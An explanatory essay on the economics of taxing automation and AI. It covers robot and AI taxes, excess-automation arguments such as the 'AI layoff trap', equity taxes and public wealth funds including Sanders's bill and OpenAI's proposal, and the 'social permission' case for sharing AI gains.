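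Guerreiro and colleagues give a formula for converting a tax on a machine's income into a tax on its purchase price. By that formula, a 27.6% tax on income corresponds to a 13% tax on the price, and a 39.6% tax to one of more than 22%. These rates are several times higher than the others, yet Slavík and Yazici estimate that taxing machines and buildings in this way, instead of at existing US rates, would bring a gain of only 0.19% of lifetime consumption, or 0.4% under their most favorable assumptions. When they wrote, the US did the opposite, taxing machines about five percentage points less than buildings.

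The tax never ends because no new generation can choose to be skilled and technology does not advance, so unskilled workers always have jobs whose pay is worth supporting. Guerreiro and colleagues argue that steady technical progress would eventually bring this tax to zero as well, because workers whose wages kept falling would stop working, leaving no pay to support.

Dividing workers into only two groups also hides the fact that many routine workers are in the middle of the wage scale, above cleaners and care workers and below managers and engineers. A robot tax raises their pay, which narrows the gap with higher earners but widens the gap with lower earners. In *Optimal Taxation of Robots*, Thuemmel (2018) models all three groups and shows that the best policy could be a tax or a subsidy. When the model is fitted to the United States, the best policy is a tax of 1.8% if people can't change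 occupation and 0.86% if they can. The second rate is lower because the tax raises routine pay, which draws some workers into routine jobs and pushes the pay back down. The gain is $21.14 per person a year in the first case and $9.22 in the second. The tax becomes negligible as robots get cheaper.

The published version, Thuemmel (2023), reverses the timetable and finds that the government should subsidize robots while they are expensive and tax them once they are cheap. It also finds that taxing robots differently from other equipment adds almost nothing, since adjusting the income tax achieves most of the available gain. The order changed between two versions of one economist's work, which is a good reason to doubt any precise schedule. The gains are more consistently small across these models, but all of them allow the government to redesign the income tax at the same time. A robot tax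 might bring larger gains if a legislature could pass it but could not pass a better income tax.

### When AI lowers the better-paid group's wages

Robots in these models mostly hurt lower earners and helped higher earners. AI may do the opposite. In *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) divide workers into cognitive and manual. They assume that traditional machinery raises cognitive pay relative to manual pay and that AI lowers it.

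Suppose an analyst earns $60 an hour and an electrician earns $40. If AI pushes the analyst's wage down to $50, the pay gap narrows and redistribution gets easier, so the government should subsidize AI and tax traditional machinery. If AI then pushes the analyst's wage down to $30, the electrician earns more and further AI widens the gap, so the government should tax AI and subsidize both traditional machinery and manual work.

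Growiec and colleagues describe the turning point as the moment when cognitive workers start to consider switching to manual jobs, but nobody can switch jobs in their equations. In the model, the turning point comes when manual workers, instead of cognitive ones, might cut their hours to claim support meant for the other group. A universal basic income doesn't change the result, because everyone receives the same amount whatever they do. The model doesn't give tax rates or a date, though Growiec and colleagues think the condition for the turning point "could soon be fulfilled".

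This timetable is nearly the reverse of the one for robots. In this model, a government that taxed AI early because the robot models favor an early tax would be taxing it when it should be subsidizing it. Much depends on whether the clerk belongs with the engineer. Growiec and colleagues group them together because both do cognitive work. If AI replaces clerks but makes engineers more productive, as older office software did, the division into routine and non-routine work describes the clerk's situation better, and the case for an early tax applies again. That case does not apply if AI replaces engineers as well as clerks.

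### If no occupation is safe

The tax rates above all come from models of machines that replaced some kinds of work and made other kinds pay better. In Guerreiro and colleagues' plan, the end date also depends on young people moving into the better-paid work. If AI could do non-routine work too, a twenty-year-old would gain little by avoiding clerical work and would be in much the same position as an older clerk, so there would be no incentive to train worth protecting. The closest case they report to this is one where the tax does not affect anyone's choice of skills, and there the robot tax is higher and fades to zero only in the very long run. Even that case includes a safe occupation, with rising pay for those already in it.

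The wage-compression argument requires only that AI hurt some workers more than others and that the losers still have jobs. Both conditions could hold for many years if, for example, AI takes over translation well before nursing. But the argument fails if AI reduces everyone's pay in the same proportion. If all wages fell by half, Costinot and Werning's formula would give a tax of zero, because relative wages wouldn't have changed. The argument also fails if people stop working altogether. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that the best robot tax is zero once robots do all the routine work, because a higher wage doesn't help someone who has no work. In both cases people might need far more help than before, but the money would have to come from other taxes.

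These models are also limited because they mostly address gaps between workers. In the models by Guerreiro and colleagues and by Costinot and Werning, the firms that make robots earn no profit, so the benefits of automation go to better-placed workers rather than company owners. If most of the gains from AI went to people who own AI companies and data centers, narrowing the pay gap between clerks and engineers would leave most of the inequality in place. Taxes on rents and on consumption would then do more to reduce it.

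Costinot and Werning's method is easier to apply to AI than their numbers are. The method requires estimates of how AI changes pay at each point of the wage scale, which evidence on factory robots up to 2007 can't provide. Even with better estimates, it would measure only the harm that comes through relative pay. In all these models, a displaced clerk accepts a lower wage and keeps working. Beraja and Zorzi's case for slowing automation starts instead with workers who temporarily lose their income and cannot borrow enough to get by.

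## The case for taxing automation because firms do too much of it

Guerreiro and colleagues are willing to accept slower automation to help clerks. Other economists see slower automation as a benefit in itself, because they think firms automate more than is good for the economy as a whole. That can happen if taxes make machines artificially cheap, if displaced workers cannot borrow, or if each firm's layoffs take customers away from other firms. These three problems have different remedies, and not all of them require a new tax.

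### A tax code that favors machines

*Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimates US taxes on labor and on machines. Payroll and income taxes, with an allowance for benefits that workers value at less than they cost, come to about 25.5% of what a firm pays for labor, or 33.5% if the public benefits that people lose when they find work are included. The effective tax on the return from equipment and software was about 20% in 2000, 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax reform. At the packing firm, the 25.5% rate would take about $12,750 of the worker's $50,000 cost. At the 10% rate, an owner who needs $5,000 a year from the machine after tax would have to earn about $5,550 before tax and pay about $550 of it.

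The tax on machines is low partly because of full expensing, which Muresianu recommends and which lets firms deduct the whole cost of an investment immediately rather than over several years. When the packing firm deducts its $100,000 in the first year, its tax bill falls by $21,000 at the 21% corporate rate. The government has in effect paid for 21% of the machine, and it later collects 21% of the earnings, so the normal return on the firm's own $79,000 bears no corporate tax. If the firm also borrows the money and deducts the interest, the tax can become a subsidy. The 2017 law allowed full expensing for most equipment through 2022. The allowance then shrank until Congress permanently restored it in July 2025, so the 5% estimate is a better guide to current law than the 10% in the paper's main calculations.

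If a machine can replace the $50,000 worker for $49,000, the firm buys it and saves $1,000. But the worker took home only about $37,000 after tax and, on the paper's assumptions, would have done the job for about 15% less than that, or a little under $32,000. The country has used $49,000 of machinery to do work she would have done for $32,000, a loss of about $17,000 if she finds no other work. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so" automation, where machines are barely better than the workers they replace. The last tasks a firm automates are usually like this, because it keeps automating until the savings run out. Discouraging firms from automating these tasks reduces output only slightly and keeps people in work.

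Acemoglu and colleagues would rather correct the existing taxes on labor and capital than add a tax on automation. In their model, as in Diamond and Mirrlees, firms make the right choices about machines once those taxes are right. They estimate that the best rates are 18.2% on labor and 26.7% on capital. Replacing the rates of the 2010s with these would cut the range of automated tasks by 4.1% and raise employment by 4.0%. The gain in welfare would be much smaller, equal to 0.38% of consumption.

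The extra jobs come from using the revenue to lower the cost of labor. In the same model, the capital tax cuts made between 2000 and the mid-2010s raised employment by about 1%, at a cost of $163,000 in revenue per job. Cutting labor taxes by the same total would have raised employment by 3.6%, at $46,000 per job. So if a government ended full expensing and kept the revenue, employment would probably fall.

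If Congress can't make that exchange, an automation tax is the second-best option in the model. With other taxes at their 2010s levels, the best rate is about 10%, so firms automate a task only if doing so cuts its cost by more than that. The tax stops the $49,000 machine but not one that does the job for $40,000. It raises employment by 1.1% and lowers net output by 0.1%. Unlike a tax on all robots, it spares machines in work that they do far better than people. One version of the reform also cuts the general tax on capital.

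The economists Lawrence Katz and Eric Zwick, in comments published with Acemoglu and colleagues' article, doubt that a tax office could tell which automation to tax. Some software replaces workers and some helps them, and firms would relabel one as the other. Zwick was confident mainly that the tax would create work for accountants. Katz adds that a machine that seems to offer its buyer little gain can still create jobs elsewhere. Self-driving trucks might save haulers little at first, but later make it worthwhile to send perishable food across the country, which would create warehouse and short-haul work. He also cites French evidence that automation raised employment in industries facing foreign competition, where taxing it could reduce employment.

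Zwick's other objection is to the claim of bias. The best tax on capital depends on how much less capital people supply when they keep less of the return. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that capital falls by 0.65% when the share of the return that investors keep falls by 1%. Zwick points to estimates of 6% to 14%. Using 6% in the paper's formula makes the rates after 2017, 5% on machines and 25.5% on labor, almost exactly optimal. These higher estimates may not apply to a permanent tax, because they come from a temporary tax break, which firms hurry to use. Still, the two tax rates alone can't show that the system is biased. Economists who would exempt the normal return to capital from tax regard full expensing as a correction.

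### Displaced workers who cannot borrow

Beraja and Zorzi (2022), in *Inefficient Automation*, give a reason for slowing automation that does not depend on a biased tax code. In their model, displaced workers take time to move to other work and can borrow only a small amount in the meantime.

Suppose a clerk loses a $50,000 job, lives on $20,000 a year while she retrains for two years, and then earns $50,000 again. If she can't borrow to spread the loss over the rest of her career, she falls behind on the rent and would gladly give up $1.50 in two years for a dollar now. The firm that replaced her can raise money at 5%, so it treats a dollar now as worth about $1.10 in two years. Fast automation lowers clerks' incomes early and raises output later. The firm decides whether to make that exchange, which is worthwhile at its own rate but not at the clerk's.

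Beraja and Zorzi argue that firms ignore how automation lowers these workers' incomes just when they reach their borrowing limits. Even a government that didn't care about inequality would want to slow automation, because doing so moves income to the years when the clerk needs it most, as a loan would have done. In the paper's numerical model, the best speed is considerably slower than the market's, and slowing to it raises welfare by 4%. That gain is far larger than the one from Guerreiro and colleagues' robot tax, but the government in this model has no other way to relieve the borrowing problem fully.

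Lending to the clerk, or insuring her income, would be a more direct remedy. In the model, slowing automation still brings important gains even with generous social insurance, so the tax addresses the hardship that other programs miss. The tax would be temporary, like Guerreiro and colleagues' tax. The argument assumes that the clerk has better-paid work to move to. If AI took that work too, she would have no higher future income to borrow against. She would need a transfer, because slowing automation would only postpone her loss.

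### Firms that lay off each other's customers

A restaurant chain that replaces its staff with machines saves their wages. The former staff eat out less, but most of the meals they no longer buy would have come from other restaurants. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, build a model around this effect. It has *N* identical firms, each with the same number of tasks and one worker per task. Each firm chooses the share of its tasks to automate, using these quantities:

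- *w* is the wage for a task, *c* is the cost of having AI do it, and *s* = *w* − *c* is the saving.
- *k* measures how quickly automation gets harder. A firm that has automated a share *α* of its tasks pays *kα* to fit AI to the next one.
- *λ* is the share of their income that workers spend on the industry's products.
- *η* is the share of lost wages that new jobs or benefits replace.

Each automated task therefore costs the industry *ℓ* = *λ*(1 − *η*)*w* in sales. The firms divide the industry's revenue equally, so the firm that automates bears only *ℓ*/*N* of this loss. It keeps automating until the cost of fitting AI to the next task, *kα*, equals the saving minus its own share of the lost sales. That gives the private rate:

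(*s* − *ℓ*/*N*) / *k*.

If the firms decided together, aiming for the largest combined profit, they would count all the lost sales. The joint rate is

(*s* − *ℓ*) / *k*.

Neither rate can go below zero or above one. A tax of *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*) per automated task charges each firm for the sales its rivals lose and lowers the private rate to the joint rate.

Let the wage be 1, the cost of AI 0.3, the spending share 0.5, the share of lost income replaced 0.3, and *k* = 1. Automating a task then saves a firm 0.7 and reduces total sales by 0.5 × (1 − 0.3) × 1 = 0.35. With very many firms, each bears almost none of that loss, so the private rate is 0.70. The joint rate is 0.35, and the tax is 0.35 per automated task.

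| | No automation | Joint rate | Private rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks automated | 0% | 35% | 70% |
| Change in profit, averaged over all tasks | 0 | +0.06 | 0 |
| Workers' income compared with before | 100% | 75.5% | 51% |

At the private rate, firms have laid off 70% of their workers and make no more profit than if nobody had automated. Lost sales cancel half the savings, and integration costs cancel the other half. No firm would gain by holding back alone, because its rivals' layoffs would still reduce its sales. An agreement to stop at 35% would fail because every member would do better by breaking it. A monopolist would choose 35% without any agreement, so the problem is worst in industries with many small competitors.

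A tax on profits, like the tax on rent at the packing firm, doesn't change how much a firm automates, because automating 70% of tasks still leaves it with the most profit after tax. A basic income raises people's living standards but doesn't change how much firms automate either, because it adds the same amount to a firm's sales whether or not the firm automates the next task. Aid that goes only to displaced workers is different, because it raises *η*. If it replaced all their lost wages, *ℓ* would be zero and the private and joint rates would be the same. If displaced workers moved to better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little, and the right policy would be to subsidize automation.

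Giving workers shares in their firms helps only slightly. In an industry of seven firms, giving workers all the profits would lower the private rate from 65% to about 61%, because most of the extra spending would still go to other firms.

The tax can benefit both workers and owners, but only if the revenue goes back to them. In the example with very many firms, if the government kept the revenue, profits would be 0.06 per task lower than with no tax. Owners would break even if they got half of the revenue back, or if the government paid all of it to workers in equal grants, since workers spend half their income in the industry.

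### Whether the spending is really lost

The argument depends on the assumption that the money firms save on wages doesn't return to them as sales. In the basic model, owners spend none of their profits in the industry. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax this, owners' spending narrows the gap between the two rates but doesn't close it for the values they consider plausible. In the example with very many firms, it makes almost no difference, because the last task a firm automates costs 0.3 for the AI and 0.7 to integrate. Together these equal the wage saved, so the task gives the owners no extra profit to spend.

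But somebody receives that money, unless the integration cost is lost working time. If AI suppliers, engineers and consultants spent half of it in the industry, as the workers did, they would add 0.5 to sales for every 0.35 that the layoff removed. The firms as a group would then gain from the layoff. The model leaves out this spending, and the omission matters more for the result than the assumption about owners. Leaving it out is reasonable for a town whose AI suppliers are far away, but less so for a country with large AI companies of its own.

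The basic model also fixes wages. In another extension, wages fall as firms automate, which shrinks both the saving and the lost sales. If the wage fell to 0.6, firms would automate only 30% of tasks, and each automated task would cost the industry 0.21 in sales instead of 0.35. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas prove that some excess automation remains whenever there are enough firms for it to start. But they assume that workers recover a fixed share of their lost income. Lower wages might also lead other employers to hire displaced workers, which would raise that share and reduce the problem further.

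The model has no central bank. If layoffs reduced spending across the economy, a central bank could cut interest rates until households and businesses spent more. Unlike a basic income, this support would grow as automation reduced demand. If it fully replaced the lost sales, *ℓ* would effectively be zero, and the joint rate in the example would rise to the private rate of 70%. Finviz, an investment site, quotes a commentator named MacDonell who argues against fears of an AI-driven slump on two grounds. He says that income from production goes to someone who is likely to spend it, and that the Federal Reserve has room to cut rates. The second argument is weaker if automation moves so much income to people who save it that even an interest rate of zero is too high. A central bank also can't direct spending to the town or industry that lost it.

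The basic model makes the losses look larger than they are, because firms produce as much after the layoffs as before and sell it at a lower price, so buyers keep the money that firms lose. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure of welfare understates consumers' gains in the version where AI raises output. In the example, the gap between the rates also closes if AI becomes easy enough to install. Once *k* falls to 0.35, even firms acting together would automate everything, because the saving on each task exceeds the lost sales. Workers would be left with 30% of their former income, but the joint rate is based only on profits, so by that standard firms would not be automating too much.

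There is no direct evidence yet that the trap exists. The evidence would be falling profits alongside mass layoffs, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that too few workers have been displaced so far for this to show. They present the trap as a weakness in how competitive markets work and do not claim it has already caused a crisis.

Workers can also lose heavily without any shortage of demand. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) models an economy where prices adjust so that everything produced is sold. Automation still lowers long-run consumption when low-skilled workers are highly exposed, retraining gets harder, old equipment quickly becomes obsolete and few people own the gains. It raises consumption when productivity gains are larger, exposure and obsolescence are lower, and ownership is wider. The first case is a deliberate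 stress test, but a rough comparison with US data puts the present economy near the boundary between the two outcomes.

### When a temporary payment would be enough

In the most direct published reply, *The Reverse Big Push*, Banerjee and Wang (2026) accept that layoffs reduce other firms' sales but dispute that every firm will automate regardless of what the others do. They model local service firms, such as law offices, that already use AI and must decide whether to keep their full teams. A full team costs the same however many clients come in but lets the firm charge more, while automated work costs money only when there is an order to fill.

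For example, suppose a law office with a full team keeps 90 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for AI, while one that automates keeps 70 cents. The full team costs $500,000 a year and the reduced one $300,000, so the full team is more profitable if sales exceed $1 million. If every firm in town keeps its team, local wages might support sales of $1.2 million each, and the office makes $580,000. If they all automate, sales might fall to $800,000 and the profit to $260,000. Both situations can last because no office gains by switching alone. In the poorer town, an office that rebuilt its team would make only $220,000.

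In such a town, the government doesn't need a permanent tax. Banerjee and Wang propose charging automated firms and paying the money to firms that keep their teams, so the policy needs no public funds. The payments end once the teams are back, because keeping them is then profitable again. Firms also have to expect the recovery, since they may continue to automate if they think local demand will keep shrinking. If too few teams are left, rebuilding costs more than it is worth, and the best policy is to let automation continue.

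Flexible wages make it less likely that both situations are possible, but don't rule it out. Local ownership doesn't rule it out either, because the fees for AI still leave the region. Banerjee and Wang treat the model in *The AI Layoff Trap* as the case where local demand affects firms too little to make keeping a team worthwhile. In that case, a lasting tax or subsidy would still be necessary.

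### A new tax or the end of an old tax break

If the tax code is the problem, Congress can end full expensing for equipment and software and use the revenue to cut payroll taxes. That requires no new tax on automation, and nobody has to decide which machines replace people. But a neutral tax code would not solve the other two problems, which are the reasons for a new charge on automation. Firms would still ignore the clerk's unpaid rent and their rivals' lost customers.

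The borrowing problem makes the better case for a tax. It requires only that displaced workers run short of money before they find other work, and the tax it supports has a natural end. The case based on lost customers supports a far higher tax on much weaker grounds. The tax of 0.35 in the example would more than double the price of AI, from 0.3 to 0.65, while Guerreiro and colleagues' robot tax starts at about 5% of the purchase price. Before setting a rate that high, a government would need to know how much of the money paid for AI comes back as spending, and how far lower interest rates could make up for the rest.

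## The case for public ownership instead of a tax

Most of the taxes described so far fall on something a tax office can observe, such as a machine, a wage, a purchase or a profit. An AI company can make its owners very rich before any of these grows much. Suppose a developer loses $5 billion a year, but its market value rises from $200 billion to $1 trillion because investors expect huge profits in the 2030s. The developer owes no corporate tax, and its shareholders owe nothing on their $800 billion gain until they sell. In *Sharing the Algorithm* (2025), Bearer-Friend and Polcz give Amazon and Uber as examples of companies that lost money for years and made large profits only once they dominated their markets.

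Bearer-Friend and Polcz, two American law professors, want the public to take shares in AI companies instead of waiting for the profits. They argue in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* that the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic rest on an expected transfer of wealth from labor to capital. If so, the shares are partly a bet that AI will displace workers, and a public holding would work like insurance. If AI replaces many clerks, the shares should be valuable when the clerks need help. The insurance would fail if AI companies displaced clerks but competed their profits away, because the gains would go to customers.

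Few people have this insurance now. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, cite US figures of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for publicly traded shares. *Universal basic capital* is the general name for giving everyone an equal stake in productive assets and the income from it.

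### How a company pays a tax in shares

Suppose a company has 100 shares and is worth $100 billion. Under a 50% equity tax, it issues 100 new shares to a public fund. The company is still worth $100 billion, but the value of each share falls from $1 billion to $500 million. An investor with 10 shares now owns 5% of the company instead of 10%. The company hands over no cash, so it can pay the tax even while it is losing money.

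The fund also gets votes. Many technology companies give founders a class of shares with extra votes. Suppose the founder holds 10 shares with ten votes each, and other investors hold 90 shares with one vote each. The founder has 100 of the 190 votes, a majority. If the fund receives as many new shares in each class as already exist, there are 380 votes, and the founder's portion drops to 26%. The fund has exactly half, so it can block any proposal that requires a majority, and it needs very few allies to pass one.

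The fund also receives half of any dividend, but many young companies pay none. Until they start paying, the fund can raise cash only by selling shares or borrowing against them.

The effect on investment depends on whether the tax also applies to later share issues. Suppose the company, now half public and worth $100 billion, wants to build a $10 billion data center. If it pays from its own cash, the fund bears half the cost and gets half the value, so the original owners gain whenever the data center is worth more than it cost. But if it has to sell shares to raise the money, and must give the fund one new share for each one it sells, the fund still owns half the company and the buyers expect shares worth the $10 billion they paid. If the data center is worth $15 billion, the company is worth $115 billion. The fund has $57.5 billion and the new investors have $10 billion, which leaves the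 original owners with $47.5 billion, down from $50 billion. They break even only if the data center is worth $20 billion, twice its cost. With a 5% tax that also applied to new shares, it would need to be worth only about $10.5 billion.

### From a minority stake to half the company

Bearer-Friend and Polcz proposed a one-time tax and did not envision a controlling stake. They named no rate, but wrote that it should be high enough to give the public a voice and compensate workers and creators while driving away as little private investment as possible. They also see the shares partly as compensation for the use of people's work and data, an argument that doesn't depend on job losses. Developers trained their models on millions of copyrighted works without permission, and on conversations and images from people who never agreed to it.

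Senator Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, goes much further, setting the rate at 50%. Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026), in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs*, say that the bill took up their framework. The bill covers companies with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI data centers, AI chips and other computing equipment, advanced robotics, or large AI models. A company with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business. The tax also applies to later share issues, including shares that employees receive as pay. A successful start-up would give up half its stock on reaching the sales threshold, so its early investors would have to allow for that from the beginning.

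A seven-member commission would vote the shares and elect as many directors as the shares allow. Those directors would promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even when this conflicts with the company's financial interests. Sanders's Senate office said in June 2026 that the public "must have the ability to slow it down", so the bill is meant to let the public restrain AI as well as receive income from it.

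The office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion, and that paying out 5% of this each year, or $350 billion, would give everyone in the country more than $1,000. Because the fund would own half of each company, the companies would have to pay $700 billion in total dividends for the fund to receive that much. Several leading developers have no profits to distribute. Under the bill, no payout may require the fund to sell shares, so the commission would have to press the profitable companies for very large dividends, borrow, or pay out less. The $7 trillion estimate also uses current share prices, which could fall if investors disliked having the government as half-owner. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress.

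### Offers from the companies

In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), which describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". The fund could invest in AI companies and in the firms that use their products, and pay the returns directly to citizens, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI proposes handing over up to 5% stake to US government* (2026). By July, OpenAI was discussing a donation of up to 5% of its own shares to start the fund, but the terms were not final. If OpenAI is worth $1 trillion, a 5% stake would be worth $50 billion, or about $150 for each American. Paying out 5% of that stake's value each year would give each person about $7 a year.

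The amount would grow if other developers joined, which is the goal, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). Axios also reports that households might receive the shares through individual investment accounts, and that Anthropic has supported capital accounts for everyone, with priority for people whose jobs are exposed to AI. Individual accounts make the benefit easy to see, but Bearer-Friend and Polcz note that they spread the votes so thinly that the public would have little influence over the companies. Growiec and his co-authors add that the scheme would stop reducing inequality if people could sell their stakes or accumulate other people's.

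An older idea, the *windfall clause*, is a voluntary contract in which an AI company promises to give away part of any extraordinary profits instead of shares. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at the University of Oxford proposed it in 2020, with a suggested threshold of around 1% of the world's economic output. That is more than $1 trillion a year, which is more than any company has ever earned. A company might sign early because it would probably never have to pay. But a trillion-dollar company that reinvested everything and reported no profit would owe nothing, which is the problem equity taxes are meant to solve.

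| Proposal | What the public gets | When the company owes it | Public votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearer-Friend and Polcz | A minority stake, rate left open | Once, on becoming an AI firm | Yes |
| Sanders's bill | 50% of the shares | At $200 million in AI sales, then with each share issue | Yes, with board seats |
| OpenAI's fund | Up to 5% of OpenAI, under discussion | By agreement | Not settled |
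| Windfall clause | Part of extreme profits | At profits of about 1% of world output | No |

### Why the owners of hardware might collect most of the gains

The September 2026 survey by Growiec and his co-authors compares these ideas with the main taxes in a single framework. They conclude that if AI can do all essential work, only policies that target the ownership of computing hardware and robots, or the income from them, will effectively reduce inequality.

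The argument starts from the fact that production needs both physical equipment and instructions for it. A warehouse robot is useless without something to direct it, and the directions are useless without the robot. One version of the framework writes output *Y* as

*Y* = [*αK*^*θ* + (1 − *α*)*S*^*θ*]^(1/*θ*).

*K* is hardware (physical capital, including chips and robots), and *S* is the cognitive work of people and AI together. *α* sets the weight of each, and a negative *θ* means that neither can easily replace the other. If *α* = 0.5 and *θ* = −1, and the economy starts with equal amounts of both, each earns half of all income. If cognitive work then grows ninefold while hardware stays the same, output rises by only 80%, and hardware's share of income rises to 90%. AI software can spread quickly to whatever hardware exists, so Growiec and his co-authors expect hardware to become the bottleneck.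 Its owners would eventually receive nearly all income, while the shares going to human work and AI software would shrink toward zero.

A token tax would therefore fall on a shrinking part of the economy. In the short run it might reduce inequality more than a general capital tax, because AI ownership is even more concentrated than ownership of capital as a whole, but later it would have little effect. A tax on all capital, with the money paid out equally, could give people the same incomes as universal basic capital. However, the owners would keep the assets and have good reasons to hide them, move them abroad or lobby for smaller payments. With universal basic capital, the payments grow automatically with the capital stock.

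The argument also affects which shares a fund should hold. If software's share of income shrinks toward zero, a stake in a developer that rents its computers would be a poor long-term investment, and the public would do better owning chips, data centers and robots. Sanders's bill covers all of these. OpenAI's donation would include them only to the extent that OpenAI owns them, although the fund could buy others.

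All of this depends on cognitive work continuing to grow faster than hardware. Elsewhere in the paper, Growiec and colleagues assume that the two grow at the same rate in the long run. By their formula, hardware's share of income would then settle below 100%, so there would still be income for a token tax to draw on. Their word "only" is too strong, because their results show that consumption taxes also reduce inequality, though less reliably. They assume that AI remains under human control and that ownership within each kind of asset stays as concentrated as it is now. They leave out how people save and how companies set prices, so the framework can't show how large a stake the public would need.

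### Property rights and the fear of a second levy

Shareholders would almost certainly sue. If the courts decided that an equity tax was a taking of property, the Constitution would require the government to pay market value for the shares, which for Sanders's fund would mean trillions of dollars. Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that Congress has broad power to tax, and that existing owners would keep every share they have. They also cite a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a Maryland tax that oyster dealers paid in shells. They think the hardest legal question is whether shares are interchangeable enough to count as a tax payment, like money, or whether the government would be seizing a particular asset. No court has decided this. Shares that trade daily on an exchange are closer to money than shares in a private company.

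Even if the tax is legal, it may be unfair. A pension fund that paid full price for shares last month would lose half their value, while a founder who had sold all their shares the month before would lose nothing. Syed, Akarma and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots*, avoid part of this objection by asking for 1% to 5% of a company's equity only if it receives major public research grants, public computing power or government contracts. Companies could then treat the shares as payment for public help, but a rich company that needed no help would give up no shares.

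Korinek and Lockwood's warning about open levies on capital applies here too, since investors who lose half a company once may expect to lose more. Sanders's bill offers some protection because its formula raises the fund's holding to 50% and no further, so Congress could take more only by changing the law. Bearer-Friend and Polcz accept that their tax would reduce investment in AI and that public influence over companies could delay some development. They consider both drawbacks smaller than the harms AI already causes, but they don't estimate the size of either.

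### Buying at the top of the market

AI share prices may be much too high. A government that bought $50 billion of shares just before a crash could lose most of the money. An equity tax avoids this risk because the fund pays nothing for its shares. But the fund would still bear half of any fall in value, so Sanders's office is only partly right that the companies, not the federal government, would bear any losses. If prices halved, the $1,000 payment would drop to about $500, which would hurt families who had come to rely on it.

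The government again risks overpaying if it gives something in exchange for the stake, such as a tax cut or lighter regulation. A stake that looks generous at today's price might turn out to be worth much less than the concession.

### The state as shareholder and regulator

Critics of Sanders's bill worry most about political control. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* argues that putting the federal government in the boardroom would slow innovation and could deprive customers of new products. The bill also poses a problem for competition, because an owner with half of every AI company gains little when one of them wins customers from another by cutting prices.

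The bill tries to limit these dangers. It forbids the commission from using its votes to coordinate competing companies, allows at most four commissioners from one party, and requires the commission to publish its votes every quarter. It also bars former commissioners from working for AI companies for five years. But the president would choose the commissioners from lists drawn up by the leaders of the House and Senate, and one party could hold all three offices. A fund without votes would give politicians less to fight over, but it would also give up the public voice that Bearer-Friend and Polcz regard as one of the main reasons for taking shares instead of cash.

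Even if its shares carried no votes, the state would profit from companies it is supposed to regulate. If a safety rule lowered the value of AI companies by a fifth, it would also cut every American's payment from Sanders's fund by about $200 a year, and the companies would use that to argue against the rule. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want the government as a shareholder partly as insurance against regulation. Governments already face a milder version of this conflict when they tax corporate profits, and a fund that owned many kinds of company would depend less on AI.

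Avi-Yonah (2026), in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms*, prefers an equity tax passed by Congress to a private deal because the tax would be more transparent and accountable, and subject to conflict-of-interest rules. In a private deal, officials could secretly trade lenient treatment for shares. The public might not receive the money either. As Fortune (2026) points out, income from the US government's existing shareholdings has no set purpose, and no current rule would direct income from AI shares to people who lose work.

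## The argument that sharing the gains keeps public permission

People who lose work to AI may need money whatever they think of AI. Company leaders and politicians often add a second reason to share the gains, which is that people who receive a share will let development continue. The argument has four premises:

1. AI companies need the public's permission to keep building.
2. People refuse permission largely because they expect others to get the gains.
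3. A share that people can see would change enough of their minds.
4. People can believe that the share will arrive and keep arriving.

The first premise would be false if companies kept building just as fast where most people objected. The second would be false if people who expected to gain from AI opposed it as much as people who expected to lose. Even if unfairness angers people, a share of the gains might not calm them, because they might find it too small or resent its source. To test the third premise, a researcher could offer a share to some people and not to others, then ask both groups about AI itself rather than the tax. The fourth would be false if people still doubted the payments after a law guaranteed them.

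The argument needs all four premises to be true. If each had a 70% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all four were true would be about 24%.

### Who makes the argument

Its best-known supporters stress different premises, and each would benefit if the conclusion were true.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, warned in January 2026 that AI could lose the "social permission" to use so much energy unless it did something useful, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft CEO urges AI developers 'to get to a point'*. In a June essay he wrote that there was "no societal permission for an AI future that hollows out entire industries". A week later he said the industry had to do "the hard work in earning the social permission", as the Miami Herald's *Microsoft's CEO sends the AI industry a strong warning* reports.

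Nadella's remedy is to make AI cheaper and more widely available, and to have companies keep their own knowledge instead of ceding it to a few models. That would spread the gains among firms, but a clerk can still lose her job at a firm that is doing well. His remedy would also suit Microsoft. The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns* points out that Microsoft's models trail the competition and that the company wants to keep business customers on its cloud and office software.

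Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a blunter case in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He favored a progressive tax, either general or aimed at the huge profits he expects AI companies to make. He wrote that billionaires who refused to support a good version would "inevitably get a bad version designed by a mob" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). He and his six cofounders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth (Fortune, 2026).

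The warning gives billionaires a reason to pay, but how much they should pay depends on how much they would otherwise expect to lose. If an angry legislature would take half their wealth and a 10% tax would prevent that, they would be better off paying the 10%. If voters were too weak to get anything passed, the same reasoning would support no tax, no matter how many clerks had lost their jobs.

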